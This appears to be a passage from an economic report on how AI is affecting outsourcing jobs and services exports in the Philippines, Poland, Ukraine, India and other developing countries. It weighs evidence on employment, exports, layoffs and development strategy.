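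Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, hiring or the company's total demand for labour. A 15% gain means the same number of chats takes 13% fewer hours, but the effect on jobs depends on how clients respond. If clients receive the whole saving as a lower price, employment in the model from the second section falls by 13% when they order no more support, falls by 7% when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and rises by 7% when it is 1.5. A low elasticity is more plausible here, since lower prices create few new support requests.

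Philippine outsourcing employment can still grow if work moves there from other countries. IBPAP estimates that the Philippines had 17% of global IT-BPM services headcount in 2025, up from 15% in 2022. If its share had stayed at 15%, the industry would have had about 1.67 million workers in 2025 instead of 1.89 million. By that calculation, the larger share accounts for roughly two-thirds of the jobs added since 2022, but the true proportion could be quite different because the shares are rounded.

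AI may have contributed to this. An AI assistant that improves workers' English and shortens their training makes a new recruit in Manila a closer substitute for an experienced American. But other low-wage countries can buy the same software, so the Philippines may not keep the advantage.

Low pay also gives clients less reason to automate. Contact centres' revenue is $20,100 per worker, or about $10 an hour assuming a 2,000-hour work year. If a worker resolves two chats an hour, the client pays $5 per chat. An AI chat agent that cost $2 per chat would save the client $3 on each one. It would save $18 per chat if it replaced an American who cost $40 an hour and worked at the same speed. Companies therefore gain more by automating their domestic call centres first, although a chat agent that was cheap and reliable enough would eventually undercut both domestic and Philippine workers.

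When a chat agent takes over a large share of enquiries, the number of jobs may fall by a much smaller share. Suppose a centre receives 400 simple enquiries that take staff five minutes each and 600 difficult ones that take 20 minutes each. A chat agent that resolves all the simple ones handles 40% of the enquiries but saves only 14% of staff hours.

Some companies have nevertheless replaced large numbers of support staff. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells AI agents, so Benioff had a reason to advertise the cut.

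Other companies have reversed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that cost-cutting had lowered service quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, then cancelled them within weeks and admitted that it still needed the staff. These reversals show that companies can overestimate AI's abilities, but chat and voice agents have since improved. In November 2026, India's trade body Nasscom said that AI could shrink the traditional call-centre market, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026).

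For now, outsourcing companies are still expanding in the Philippines. Ammachchi reports that the customer-service company Concentrix plans a 4,000-job site in Quezon City, and that Omega Healthcare wants to double its Philippine workforce to 5,000. Clients could postpone these plans if they expect American restrictions on offshore call centres.

### What do the totals miss?

Call centres can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year. At that rate, if an AI assistant made 130 of a centre's 1,000 jobs unnecessary, the centre could shed them in under three months. The people who lost out would be applicants, who don't appear in any count of layoffs. Punongbayan recommends closely watching job openings for new entrants, partly because of the Stanford payroll study's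 findings on young Americans.

Philippine law also allows employers to put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without formally ending their employment. Ammachchi notes that Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, because announcements can attract regulators' attention, and that many use floating status instead. If employers still count suspended workers as staff, the industry's headcount includes people who have no work.

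In November 2025, weeks after an earthquake and a typhoon, more than 400 Wipro outsourcing workers in Cebu learned they would go on floating status. They would receive no pay and could not look for similar work, according to a Rappler report reposted as MEXC's *After back-to-back disasters, 400 Cebu BPO workers face job uncertainty* (2025). A labour advocate told Rappler that the practice is legal but that companies use it to push workers into resigning, to avoid paying benefits that grow with length of service. Wipro had not responded when Rappler published the allegation. Ammachchi reports that the stated reason for the suspensions was poor performance.

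The American company TTEC faces similar allegations. More than 60 people who worked on its contract with the phone company Verizon in Iloilo City have filed a complaint of illegal dismissal. The BPO Industry Employees Network, a workers' group that supports them, estimates that at least 1,500 employees across the country may have been affected, according to Daily Guardian's *TTEC calls Philippine layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back*. The group also alleges that TTEC kept people on floating status without telling them when they might return to work. TTEC calls the layoffs "need-based" and says the market for its services remains strong.

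Accounts of the TTEC dispute differ on its cause. Ammachchi reports that former employees told the labour department that Verizon had ended its contract. Workers quoted in Hiyaw's *BPO Workers File Illegal Dismissal Complaint Against Company in Iloilo* said the company had suspended them for "excessive appointment setting". AI does not appear in either account or in the reasons reported for the suspensions at Wipro.

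Philippine tribunals have disagreed about when floating status is lawful. In a case described by the Supreme Court of the Philippines, a labour commission found that the outsourcing firm Innodata had validly suspended a group of workers, but the Court of Appeals overturned that decision and awarded the workers damages.

Even using the workers' group's estimate for TTEC, the suspensions there and at Wipro total only about 1,900 people, or 0.1% of the industry's workforce. Hidden suspensions would have to be more than 30 times that number to cancel out the 70,000 jobs that IBPAP says the industry added in 2025. They are therefore unlikely to explain the growth, but they could make a future decline show up later in the totals.

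## How are Poland, Ukraine and Romania faring?

Poland's business-services exports grew by 14% in 2025 while employment stayed near half a million. The gap could mean AI is letting each person do more work, but exchange rates, higher pay and a long move into specialised work could explain nearly all of it. Ukraine's computer-services exports grew by 4% in the first half of 2026. The job market for web developers there is weakening, while defence companies are hiring in record numbers. Romania is harder to judge. Endava, a London-based software supplier with large centres there, is shrinking, but it has withdrawn its recent accounts.

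### Why do clients pay more for Eastern Europe?

Programmers and office staff in Eastern Europe cost more than those in India or the Philippines, so the region competes more on proximity and skill than on price. XYZ's *Five trends shaping modern business services centers in Poland* reports that the Danish IT company KMD opened an office in Warsaw because the city was an hour's flight from its headquarters. KMD's second Polish office is next to the airport terminal in Gdańsk.

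Many of the largest employers in the Polish sector are foreign companies that run their own centres. The Swiss bank UBS employs more than 8,000 people in Poland, and Citigroup, Nordea and State Street each employ more than 6,000. New centres tend to be much smaller. Dariusz Kubacki, who runs KMD's Polish business and advises the trade body ABSL, told XYZ that many investors now plan centres with fewer than 100 staff, for example 70 specialists with doctorates in one field.

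Being close to the client matters more when projects are small. In the second section's example, an offshore team saves the client $60 an hour but costs $250,000 to coordinate. Suppose a Polish team saves only $35 an hour but costs $50,000 to coordinate, because managers can visit for the day and everyone keeps similar hours.

| Size of project | Gain from a distant team | Gain from a Polish team |
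|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | $350,000 | $300,000 |
| 2,500 hours | −$100,000 | $37,500 |
| 1,000 hours | −$190,000 | −$15,000 |

With these numbers, the Polish team is the better choice for projects of about 1,430 to 8,000 hours. If agents shrink a 10,000-hour project to 2,500 hours, it might move from India to Poland instead of back to the client's country. But replacing a Polish worker entirely with an agent saves the client more than replacing an Indian worker, because the Polish worker costs more.

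Kubacki describes many recent investors as mid-sized European companies for which Poland is the first location outside their home region. This fits the idea that smaller projects favour nearby countries. However, companies were already opening small, specialised centres there before agents could do much of the work.

### How much of Poland's growth comes from exchange rates and pay?

ABSL estimates that exports rose from $42.3 billion in 2024 to $48.4 billion in 2025. Exports per worker rose by more than $10,000, or at least 11.5%, to $96,700. These figures imply a workforce of about 500,000, roughly 2% more than the nearly 490,000 of a year earlier. Another Polish industry association, Pro Progressio, had expected the workforce to shrink by about 1% in 2025, which would have been the sector's first decline.

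ABSL reports exports in dollars, but Polish centres pay their staff in zlotys and bill many of their clients in euros. On average, the euro was worth about 4% more in dollars in 2025 than in 2024, and the zloty about 6% more. Without these currency changes, exports would have grown by about 10% if centres charged only in euros, or about 8% if only in zlotys. Exchange rates could therefore account for at most nearly half of the increase, and less if many contracts are in dollars.

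Higher pay can also raise exports per worker, especially in company-owned centres. Such a centre has no outside customer to set a price, so it usually charges its parent company its costs plus a small margin. Suppose salaries make up 70% of a centre's costs and rise by 8%. The centre then charges 5.6% more per worker in zlotys, or 12% more in dollars after a 6% currency gain. That is about the whole increase that ABSL reports, even though nobody in the example has become more productive. (The 8% is an assumption, and an outsourcing firm that competes for clients may not be able to pass on a pay rise in full.)

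This way of charging can also hide the effect of AI. If agents enabled 80 people to do the work of 100, the centre would bill for 80, so its exports would fall by a fifth while exports per worker stayed the same. ABSL presents rising exports per worker as clear evidence that Polish services are becoming more valuable, but at company-owned centres the rise mainly reflects higher costs per worker.

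### Why is the share of junior jobs falling?

ABSL reports that the share of junior roles at the centres is falling, which raises the average cost of a worker. More than half of the sector's staff are now over 35, whereas a year earlier 46% were 35 or older.

ABSL also reports that mid-office work, such as analytics and cybersecurity, grew from just over 54% of the centres' processes to 63% in a year. But knowledge-intensive work, which should overlap heavily with mid-office work, rose only from 58.6% to nearly 60%. A real change in the centres' work that large should have raised both shares sharply, so some of the mid-office increase may come from changes in how ABSL or the centres classify the work.

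Kubacki believes AI is taking over jobs that companies created for juniors five to ten years ago. He expects junior jobs to return once centres have reorganised and can hire graduates who grew up using AI. Wiktor Doktór, Pro Progressio's president, told XYZ that companies talk about AI a lot but have put little of it into practice and have not yet seen measurable savings.

Surveys suggest that AI use is much wider. Nearly 85% of centre leaders told ABSL that they had adopted generative AI. Poland Insight's *The End of Simple Processes* cites a survey by the recruitment company Hays in which the share of staff using AI tools at work rose from 37% to 60% in a year. Doktór could still be right about savings, since an accountant who uses a chatbot to write emails counts as a user but does the same job as before.

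Junior jobs can also disappear because companies move them to cheaper countries. Hays reports that simple processes are increasingly leaving Poland. Investors created many IT-support jobs there two or three years ago, but now find Poland less financially attractive for such work.

Layoffs at individual centres also don't clearly point to AI. XYZ lists Intel, HSBC and Shell among the companies that announced cuts in 2024–25, while the British bank NatWest said it would leave Poland. Credit Suisse is also on the list, but its rival UBS had taken it over, and a takeover is reason enough to cut duplicate jobs. Mercedes, Scania and Klarna opened centres over the same period.

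In the Hays survey, 82% of companies planned to hire in 2026, but only 38% expected their headcount to grow, so many were replacing people who leave or looking for different skills. Hays found that 41% of employers see a shortage of specialists and managers, whereas only 0.5% of the leaders ABSL surveyed called talent shortages a serious challenge. Hays earns money by finding candidates, and ABSL wants to attract investors to Poland, so each has a reason to favour the result it reported.

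The gap between output and jobs also opened before AI could have caused much of it. Between 2021 and 2023, the sector's value added (its output minus what it buys from others) rose by 46% in dollars, or about 21% a year. Employment rose by 22%, or about 10% a year, leaving a gap of roughly 10 percentage points a year. In 2025, exports grew about 12 points faster than employment, and exchange rates could account for as much as six of those points. Exports and value added are different measures, but there is no sign that the gap has widened much since AI arrived.

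Employment growth has slowed from about 10% a year to about 2%. The end of the pandemic boom and the loss of simple work to cheaper countries contributed to the slowdown, and AI may have too.

### Is AI or the war changing Ukrainian IT?

Ukraine exported $3.343 billion of computer services in the first half of 2026, 4.1% more than a year earlier, according to central bank data in IT Ukraine Association's *Ukraine’s IT exports grew by 4.1% in H1 2026* (2026). Lviv IT Cluster's *Ukraine’s IT Service Export Remains Resilient* (2026) reports that total services exports grew faster, by 5.8%. Computer services make up 41% of that total, so exports of other services must have grown by about 7%.

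American clients accounted for $99 million of the $133 million increase in computer services exports. Sales to Britain fell by 5.5% and those to Germany by 14.6%. AI doesn't explain this difference well, because German companies have no obvious lead over American ones in replacing programmers with agents. The country figures are also imprecise, because international companies often sign contracts in Malta and Cyprus for work they use elsewhere. Those two countries together account for 16% of the exports.

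DOU, a Ukrainian job site for IT workers, carried 44,052 vacancies in the first half of 2026, 7% more than in the previous six months, according to Delo.ua's *Бум DefTech та криза Front-end*. razomua.media's *Record IT vacancies in 2025* reports that the 41,000 vacancies in the second half of 2025 were already the most since 2021.

Much of this growth came from the defence industry. Defence companies posted 6,523 vacancies in the first half of 2026, more than the 5,915 they posted in all of 2025 (razomua.media's *In Six Months — More Job Openings Than Throughout 2025*). dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of AI/ML vacancies in the Ukrainian IT market* (2025) gives a total of 78,100 vacancies for 2025, which can be used to separate defence companies from other employers.

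| Vacancies on DOU | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence companies | about 2,960 | 6,523 | +121% |
| Other employers | about 36,090 | 37,529 | +4% |
| Total | 39,050 | 44,052 | +13% |

Defence companies therefore account for about 70% of the increase over the 2025 average. Their foreign sales are missing from the computer-services figures, so the boom affects vacancies much more than it affects recorded exports. It could reduce those exports if engineers leave commercial projects for defence work.

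The boom has done little for web developers. Compared with the second half of 2025, vacancies fell by 515 in front-end development (the part of a website that visitors see), and by 242 for PHP and 198 for Node.js, two common tools for the server side. Vacancies for C++, a language often used in devices such as drones, rose by 184, or 46%. Hardware vacancies rose by 558, and those in the "military affairs" category by 1,093.

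The fall in web vacancies in Ukraine probably reflects a shortage of work, because emigration and military service can't explain it. Both reduce the number of available programmers, so each vacancy should attract fewer applicants, but Delo.ua reports record competition for front-end and mobile jobs. Some clients may be avoiding Ukraine because of missile attacks and power cuts, which would reduce demand for many kinds of commercial programming at once.

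AI would explain why web work in particular is doing badly, since building ordinary websites is among the things coding agents do best. Web development lost share on Upwork too. But mobile development gained share there, while mobile vacancies on DOU fell to a very low level in June. If agents could easily replace mobile developers, mobile work should have declined on both sites. Front-end was already the most competitive field on DOU in 2025. AI is therefore a plausible cause of the fall in web vacancies, but weak commercial demand could have caused much of it.

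AI is also creating some jobs, mostly for experienced people. The Ukrainian non-profit AI House estimates that the country's AI workforce grew by 18% in 2026 to 7,200, according to *Ukraine's AI workforce grows 18%, but experienced engineers remain scarce, study shows* (Shakhova, 2026). That is an increase of about 1,100 people in an IT sector of around 305,000. Of 594 vacancies AI House examined, 59% were for senior or lead specialists and only 5% for trainees and juniors. The share of Ukrainian AI specialists who live in Ukraine rose from 80% to 84%, so emigration does not seem to be shrinking this group.

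### What do EPAM and Endava show about the region?

EPAM is an American software supplier with large staffs in Poland and Ukraine. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.426 billion, up 2.3% from a year earlier, or 2.5% excluding acquisitions and currency changes (EPAM (2026)). EPAM's *Fourth Quarter 2025*, published in February, forecast full-year growth of 3–6% on the second measure, so the third quarter's growth was below that range.

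EPAM had about 62,850 employees at the end of 2025. About 56,600 of them worked on client projects, 2.7% more than a year earlier. It had more than 7,000 employees in Poland in July 2025, according to the City of Poznan's *EPAM Poland Officially Enters the Poznan IT Market*. That is about a ninth of the total, so EPAM's worldwide growth is weak evidence of its hiring in any one country.

Endava is doing much worse. Its revenue for January to March 2026 was £178.5 million, down 8.4% from a year earlier, while its headcount fell only 1.2%, to 11,225 (Endava). Its profit before tax and one-off items fell from 12.6% of revenue to 1.8%. It also wrote off £364.6 million of goodwill (what it paid for other companies above the value of their identifiable assets) because it now expects weaker results for years.

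These figures may overstate Endava's performance. In November, Endava warned investors not to rely on its results for the nine months to March, according to EconoTimes' *Endava Expects Fiscal 2026 Restatement After Missing Annual Report Deadline* (2026). It had wrongly recorded revenue from deals with companies that were both its customers and its suppliers. Endava puts the correction at 2–4% of a year's revenue. If the whole correction reduces revenue for those nine months, the decline grows from 7.6% to roughly 10–13%.

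Endava's management blamed uneven demand, slow decisions and clients' close scrutiny of technology spending. The company reported that "AI driven business" had grown from 5% to 15% of revenue in a year. If those figures are right, AI revenue rose by about £17 million while all other revenue fell by £33 million, or 18%. As at TCS, relabelling work as AI may exaggerate both changes, and the coming restatement makes them less certain. Endava, like Persistent and Coforge, is much smaller than the largest Indian firms, but it hasn't matched those two companies' fast growth.

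These Endava results don't break down headcount by country, so they don't show whether the company cut jobs in Romania. A single troubled company is also a poor substitute for national statistics on employment and services exports. Even a fall in Romanian IT employment would not necessarily be due to AI. In January 2025, Romania ended an income-tax exemption for software workers, which made it more expensive for employers to offer the same take-home pay.

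### Does the pattern match what AI would do?

Poland's exports grew while employment stayed nearly flat. This resembles the case in the second section's model where clients buy somewhat more as prices fall, but a change this large is hard to attribute to AI. If suppliers pass on 80% of their savings, as in the earlier examples, the average Polish worker would have had to produce 72% more in a single year to raise exports per worker by 11.5%. Removing a 6% currency gain lowers the required increase to 29%. Demirer and colleagues found a gain of about that size in software releases, but it came over three generations of AI tools, and many people in Polish centres work in finance and administration, not programming.

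The model also assumes that a supplier keeps selling the same service. A Polish centre that switches from invoice processing to cybersecurity will earn more per worker even if it uses no AI. Value added per worker was already rising by about 9% a year between 2021 and 2023, so a longer shift into specialised work explains most of the Polish pattern better than AI does. AI has probably sped up the decline in junior roles, though moving work to cheaper countries has the same effect.

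Endava's revenue per worker fell by about 7%, whereas it rises in all five of the model's simple cases in the earlier table. In the model, revenue per worker falls only if suppliers cut prices by more than they save on labour. In practice, it can also fall if a company loses work faster than it reduces its staff, which would fit Endava's account of weak demand.

Ukraine is the hardest of the three to assess because its figures cover exports and vacancies but not the number of people doing export work. Exports rose 4%, and vacancies outside defence companies also rose 4%, which suggests slow growth. There is no sign yet that exporters are managing with far fewer people.

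A better test would compare centres that keep doing the same work. If a Polish centre needs fewer staff hours to process 1,000 invoices after it introduces agents, while centres without agents need as many as before, AI is probably responsible. Exports per worker can't show this, especially when measured in dollars.

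## Can poorer countries still develop by exporting services?

Poorer countries can still earn more by exporting services, but service exports employ far fewer people than factories once did, and AI could lower their prices. India's software exports grew by 8.2% to $221.4 billion in FY26, according to Reserve Bank of India data in Lan's *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (2026). Uzbekistan, which entered the market much later, more than doubled its IT exports in two years. Economists disagree about whether such growth can last and how much of a country's population it can lift out of poverty.

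### What did factories do for poor countries?

Most countries that became rich did so by moving people from farms into factories, and later into offices. A farm worker with little schooling could learn to run a sewing machine in weeks and produce far more than on the land. Factories could also sell to the whole world, so their growth didn't depend on what their poor neighbours could afford.

Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, found that the manufacturing route to development has been closing. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), he shows that manufacturing's share of jobs rises and then falls as a country gets richer, but that in later industrialisers it peaks at a lower level and a lower income. The share peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy at incomes of around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, while in India and many African countries it seems to have peaked at around $700.

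Rodrik blames the trend on automation and trade. Machines reduced the number of workers a factory needed, and falling world prices drove out producers in countries that had opened to imports without a strong manufacturing industry. Asia's successful exporters mostly escaped the trend. It isn't universal elsewhere, either. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues found in *A Manufacturing (Re)Naissance?* (2023) that manufacturing's share of jobs had risen again in parts of Africa. But much of that growth was in small unregistered firms selling to local customers, which are a weaker route to wealth than export factories.

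### Could services take their place?

The trade economist Richard Baldwin is a main proponent of the idea that services could replace factories as a route to development. In *Globotics and Development*, Baldwin and Forslid (2020) argue that automation is removing factory jobs while digital technology makes it possible to sell office work across borders. They expect more countries to follow India's route than China's. Much of the opportunity lies in work that companies buy from each other, such as bookkeeping or checking insurance claims. Few governments stop a company from sending its invoices abroad for processing, whereas a foreign doctor needs a licence to treat patients.

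India delivered 91.7% of its software-services exports remotely in FY26, according to *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (未尽研究, 2026), a Chinese analysis of data from India's central bank.

Even before AI, people doubted that exporting services could create enough jobs. Most software jobs require a degree and good English, which rules out most people who would once have worked in factories. According to Slashdot's summary of a 2025 note by the brokerage Bernstein, growth forecasts for India rely on about 500 million people now aged 5 to 24 finding productive work over two decades, or about 25 million a year. The Indian IT industry added about 134,000 jobs in FY26, enough for about one in 190 of the people who would need work each year.

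Service exports can still pay for imports and support other jobs at home, because programmers spend their salaries on housing, restaurants and school fees. But even before AI, these exports did more to earn foreign currency than to provide mass employment.

### How could AI make an exporter poorer?

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make the pessimistic argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Their argument depends on a country's terms of trade, which is the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports.

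1. Poor countries have plenty of labour and little capital, so they export things that take a lot of labour to make.
2. AI saves labour. As it gets cheaper, it pushes down the price of the work these countries sell.
3. The oil, medicines and machinery they import don't get cheaper at the same rate, so their terms of trade worsen.
4. World output still rises, because the same work now takes fewer people. The gains go mainly to the buyers of the work and the owners of the technology, most of whom are in rich countries.
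5. A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers. No institution does this between countries on a comparable scale.

In the model from the second section, an exporter can lose while the world gains. If clients buy little more as prices fall, revenue drops by 15% and headcount by 22%. A country that exported $40 billion of services would then earn $34 billion, so it would have $6 billion less to spend on imports, even though its clients would receive 18% more work.

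Whether the country as a whole is worse off depends on what the displaced workers do next. In their old jobs they brought in about $8.6 billion. If they can produce at least 70% as much elsewhere, they make up for the lost $6 billion. If they produce only a third as much, for example by driving taxis, the country loses about $3 billion a year, not counting the cost of the agents, which it probably has to import.

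Korinek and Stiglitz's argument depends on AI replacing more of a poor country's exportable labour than it makes valuable, and on the displaced workers having no alternative nearly as good. The argument is theoretical and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how large the loss would be.

Indian export data offer slight support for the view that this route is getting harder. The Chinese analysis reports that India's IT services exports grew by 12% in FY26, while its business process outsourcing exports hardly grew. A country without many engineers would normally start with call centres and back-office work. If that market has stopped growing, the next country to try it has to take business from India or the Philippines. But one year's figures don't show whether growth was weak because prices fell or because work moved to other countries.

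### Could AI help more people to export?

AI could also help poorer countries export services. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues described in the section on the Philippines, an AI assistant helped inexperienced support workers far more than experienced ones. If that holds more widely, a country with many capable but inexperienced workers could sell services that used to require years of training.

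AI can also help small firms reach foreign customers by translating their offers, drafting contracts and answering enquiries at night. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that better automatic translation on eBay raised American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through the site by about 11%. A seller in Peru with American customers should benefit in the same way, although the study measured sales in the other direction.

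Access to good advice may not be enough. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could consult by phone. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners already doing well improved by about 15%, while those doing badly did about 8% worse. The weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems. In customer support, where the assistant could draw on thousands of solved cases of the same kind, weaker workers gained more than stronger ones.

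The optimistic argument depends on people remaining part of the service. A better-trained worker in Nairobi gains nothing if the client can buy the finished work from an agent. The argument also depends on demand growing, because beginners in every country can use the same tools. If they all become more productive and clients order little more, prices fall, as Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

So both arguments could be right at different times. Agents may let more people export services while the agents still need supervision, but those people lose their market once agents can finish the work alone.

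### How much does each country depend on these exports?

A simple measure of dependence is the sector's exports divided by GDP. The table uses rounded GDP estimates and the export figures from this section and the first section. The Philippine figure counts all the industry's revenue as exports. The last two columns show the effect of a 20% fall in these exports.

| Country | Sector exports | GDP | Dependence | Lost earnings | Loss as share of GDP |
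|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2025 | $40.3bn | $490bn | 8.2% | $8.1bn | 1.6% |
| India, FY26 | $221.4bn | $3.9tn | 5.7% | $44.3bn | 1.1% |
| Poland, 2025 | $48.4bn | $1.04tn | 4.7% | $9.7bn | 0.9% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | $6.66bn | $210bn | 3.2% | $1.3bn | 0.6% |
| Uzbekistan, 2025 | $0.73bn | $140bn | 0.5% | $0.15bn | 0.1% |

India's dependence would be 6.3% using Nasscom's higher export figure of $246 billion. Poland's is lower than the 6.1% reported by ABSL, whose figure would imply a GDP of less than $800 billion. ABSL probably used an older GDP figure or a different measure of the sector.

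The lost exports would be much larger relative to each country's current-account deficit, roughly the amount by which its payments abroad exceed its earnings from abroad, than relative to its GDP. India's deficit was about $23 billion in FY25, and losing $44 billion of exports would have nearly tripled it. The Philippine deficit was about $17.5 billion in 2024, and a loss of $8 billion would have raised it by almost half. Services exports also use few imported inputs. When the Philippines loses a dollar of electronics exports, it saves part of that dollar by buying fewer foreign chips. Losing a dollar of call-centre revenue saves much less on imports, because most of that revenue pays local salaries and rent.

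The damage would be smaller in practice. A fall in export income weakens the currency, which makes imports more expensive and helps other exporters, and people who lose their jobs buy fewer foreign goods. A 20% fall is also more than most analysts expect soon. *India’s IT Giants Are Cutting Jobs for the First Time* (Ellison, 2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Motilal Oswal that AI could eliminate 9–12% of the Indian industry's revenue over four years.

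AI could also raise income in the rest of the economy. Tom Orlik, chief economist of Bloomberg Economics, estimates in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could raise India's annual GDP growth by up to 0.9 percentage points. At that rate, the extra output would exceed the loss in the table within about 15 months. But 0.9 points is the upper limit, and more productive Indian hospitals and shops wouldn't replace the lost dollars or necessarily hire the programmers.

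### Why would so few jobs matter so much?

India's roughly six million IT workers are only about 1% of its workforce, according to The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026). They make up a much larger share of the small group of Indians with money to spend.

A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast put the number of middle-class income taxpayers, those earning between 500,000 and 10 million rupees a year, at about 40 million. IT workers would make up 15% of this group if all of them belonged to it, but the true share is lower because many entry-level workers earn less than 500,000 rupees.

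Consumer spending is similarly concentrated. The venture capital firm Blume Ventures counts 140 million people in India's "consuming class", living in 30 million households, according to Scroll's *One billion Indians lack purchasing power*. Deshwale reports from the same study that this tenth of the population accounts for two-thirds of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. At most a fifth of those households could include one of the six million IT workers. The actual share is lower because some couples both work in IT and many IT workers earn too little to be in the consuming class.

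The effect on tax revenue depends on which workers lose their jobs. Since April 2025, most Indians earning up to 1.2 million rupees a year have owed no income tax, so the government loses little income tax when a new graduate hire is laid off. Experienced testing and maintenance staff, who now seem to be less in demand, are more likely to pay it. If they lose their jobs and spend less, the government also collects less sales tax.

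Property demand could fall even earlier. A programmer needs a steady salary to repay a 20-year mortgage, so fear of losing the job may be enough to delay the purchase. IT workers are also concentrated in a few cities, including Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune. Job losses that hardly show in national figures could leave those cities with empty offices and unsold flats.

Household income can also suffer without layoffs. Outlook Business' *How AI’s Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India* reports that growth in Indian IT firms' staff costs has slowed from 19% to 5%. Since those costs are employees' pay, the industry is already adding much less to middle-class spending than it did during the boom.

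### Where does the $75 billion estimate come from?

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service that has called India ["patient zero"] for AI job losses. Ellison reports the estimate as follows: if a workforce of 15 million in outsourcing and GCCs fell by 30% over two years, India's top consuming class would shrink by about 5 million people and annual spending power would fall by about $75 billion. Ellison's article is a second-hand account and gets the name of Standard Chartered's chief executive wrong, so its details need some caution.

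The arithmetic seems to be that 30 percent of 15 million is 4.5 million workers, which rounds up to 5 million, and that $75 billion divided by 5 million is $15,000 per worker.

Breakingviews' figure of 15 million workers looks too high. It may come from Bernstein's open letter to the Indian prime minister, which used a range of 10–15 million for IT services, GCCs and business process outsourcing (Moneylife, *Bernstein Writes Open Letter to PM Modi*, 2026). NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) counts more than 9 million technology and customer-service workers, and Nasscom counts 5.95 million in the technology industry. The wider counts may include people who serve Indian customers, whose jobs don't depend on exports, although AI could replace them too.

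The $15,000 figure is also doubtful if it means spending per person. Breakingviews may have treated income as spending, since Blume's consuming class begins at an income of $14,000. If each of the 140 million people in that class spent $15,000 a year, their spending would total $2.1 trillion. Andaman Partners' *India Is Emerging as the World’s Next Major Consumer Market* (2026) puts the consumption of all Indian households at $2.4 trillion. That would leave $0.3 trillion for the other 90% of the population. Rajagopalan (2024), however, reports that the top 20% of earners accounted for only 36% of consumption before the pandemic.

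The $15,000 figure is more believable for a household, since thirty million households spending that much would account for about 19% of national consumption. But it is still a lot for an average outsourcing worker's household to lose. *Outsourcing 2.0*, by the Indian investment firm Marcellus, assumes that GCC jobs pay an average of 700,000 rupees a year, or roughly $7,500 at recent exchange rates. The table shows the effect of a 30% job cut under each set of assumptions.

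| Workforce | Jobs lost | Spending lost at $15,000 per job | Spending lost at $7,500 per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 4.5 million | $68bn | $34bn |
| 9 million | 2.7 million | $41bn | $20bn |
| 5.95 million | 1.8 million | $27bn | $13bn |

The figures range from about 0.6% to 2.8% of household consumption, assuming that nobody who loses a job finds another or lives on savings.

They also leave out the effect on other people's incomes. Rajagopalan notes that India's urban workers suffered badly when well-off households spent less during the pandemic lockdowns, and that mass layoffs could have a similar effect. Marcellus assumes that each dollar of GCC pay eventually adds $2.30 to the economy. If the same were true of lost pay, a direct loss of $27 billion would grow to about $62 billion. That multiplier is an investor's assumption and probably too high, but some knock-on loss is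 certain. A total loss to the economy of $75 billion therefore isn't absurd, though the stated basis for that figure is weak.

The timing is the least plausible part of the estimate. A 30% cut over two years would eliminate more than two million jobs a year in a workforce of 15 million. Ellison cites projections of 25,000–35,000 tech job losses in India for all of 2026, and Nasscom's count of the industry's jobs was still rising in FY26. The estimate helps show how much damage a collapse would do, but there is no sign in current employment figures that one has begun.

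### How exposed and how ready are developing countries?

International organisations agree that a smaller share of jobs is exposed to AI in poor countries than in rich ones, though they define exposure differently. The IMF's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) classes about 60% of jobs in advanced economies as exposed, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

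These averages don't describe exporters well. A poor country scores low because many of its people farm or sell goods in the street, but the workers in its export offices do the work that AI handles best.

Readiness means having the electricity, internet access and skills to use AI. *Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), an ILO and World Bank study of Latin America, found that nearly half the workers whose jobs could benefit from AI would be unable to use it because of poor digital access. Low readiness can also protect workers, since an office without reliable internet won't automate its clerks' work soon. It doesn't protect exporters, because a call centre in Madagascar loses its work when a client in Paris installs a chat agent, however slowly Madagascar itself adopts AI.

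The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that differences in readiness for AI could widen the gap between countries in Asia and the Pacific after decades of narrowing. For services exporters, AI would widen the gap if clients abroad automated the work they now buy before local firms learned to sell anything new.

World Bank research on South Asia suggests that hiring has already weakened. Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* summarises two of the bank's regional reports. In October 2025, the bank found that after ChatGPT's release, job listings had fallen by about 20% in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgment. In April 2026, it reported slower hiring at subsidiaries of multinationals and at firms that supply global companies. The slower hiring could also reflect trade disputes or cautious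 clients.

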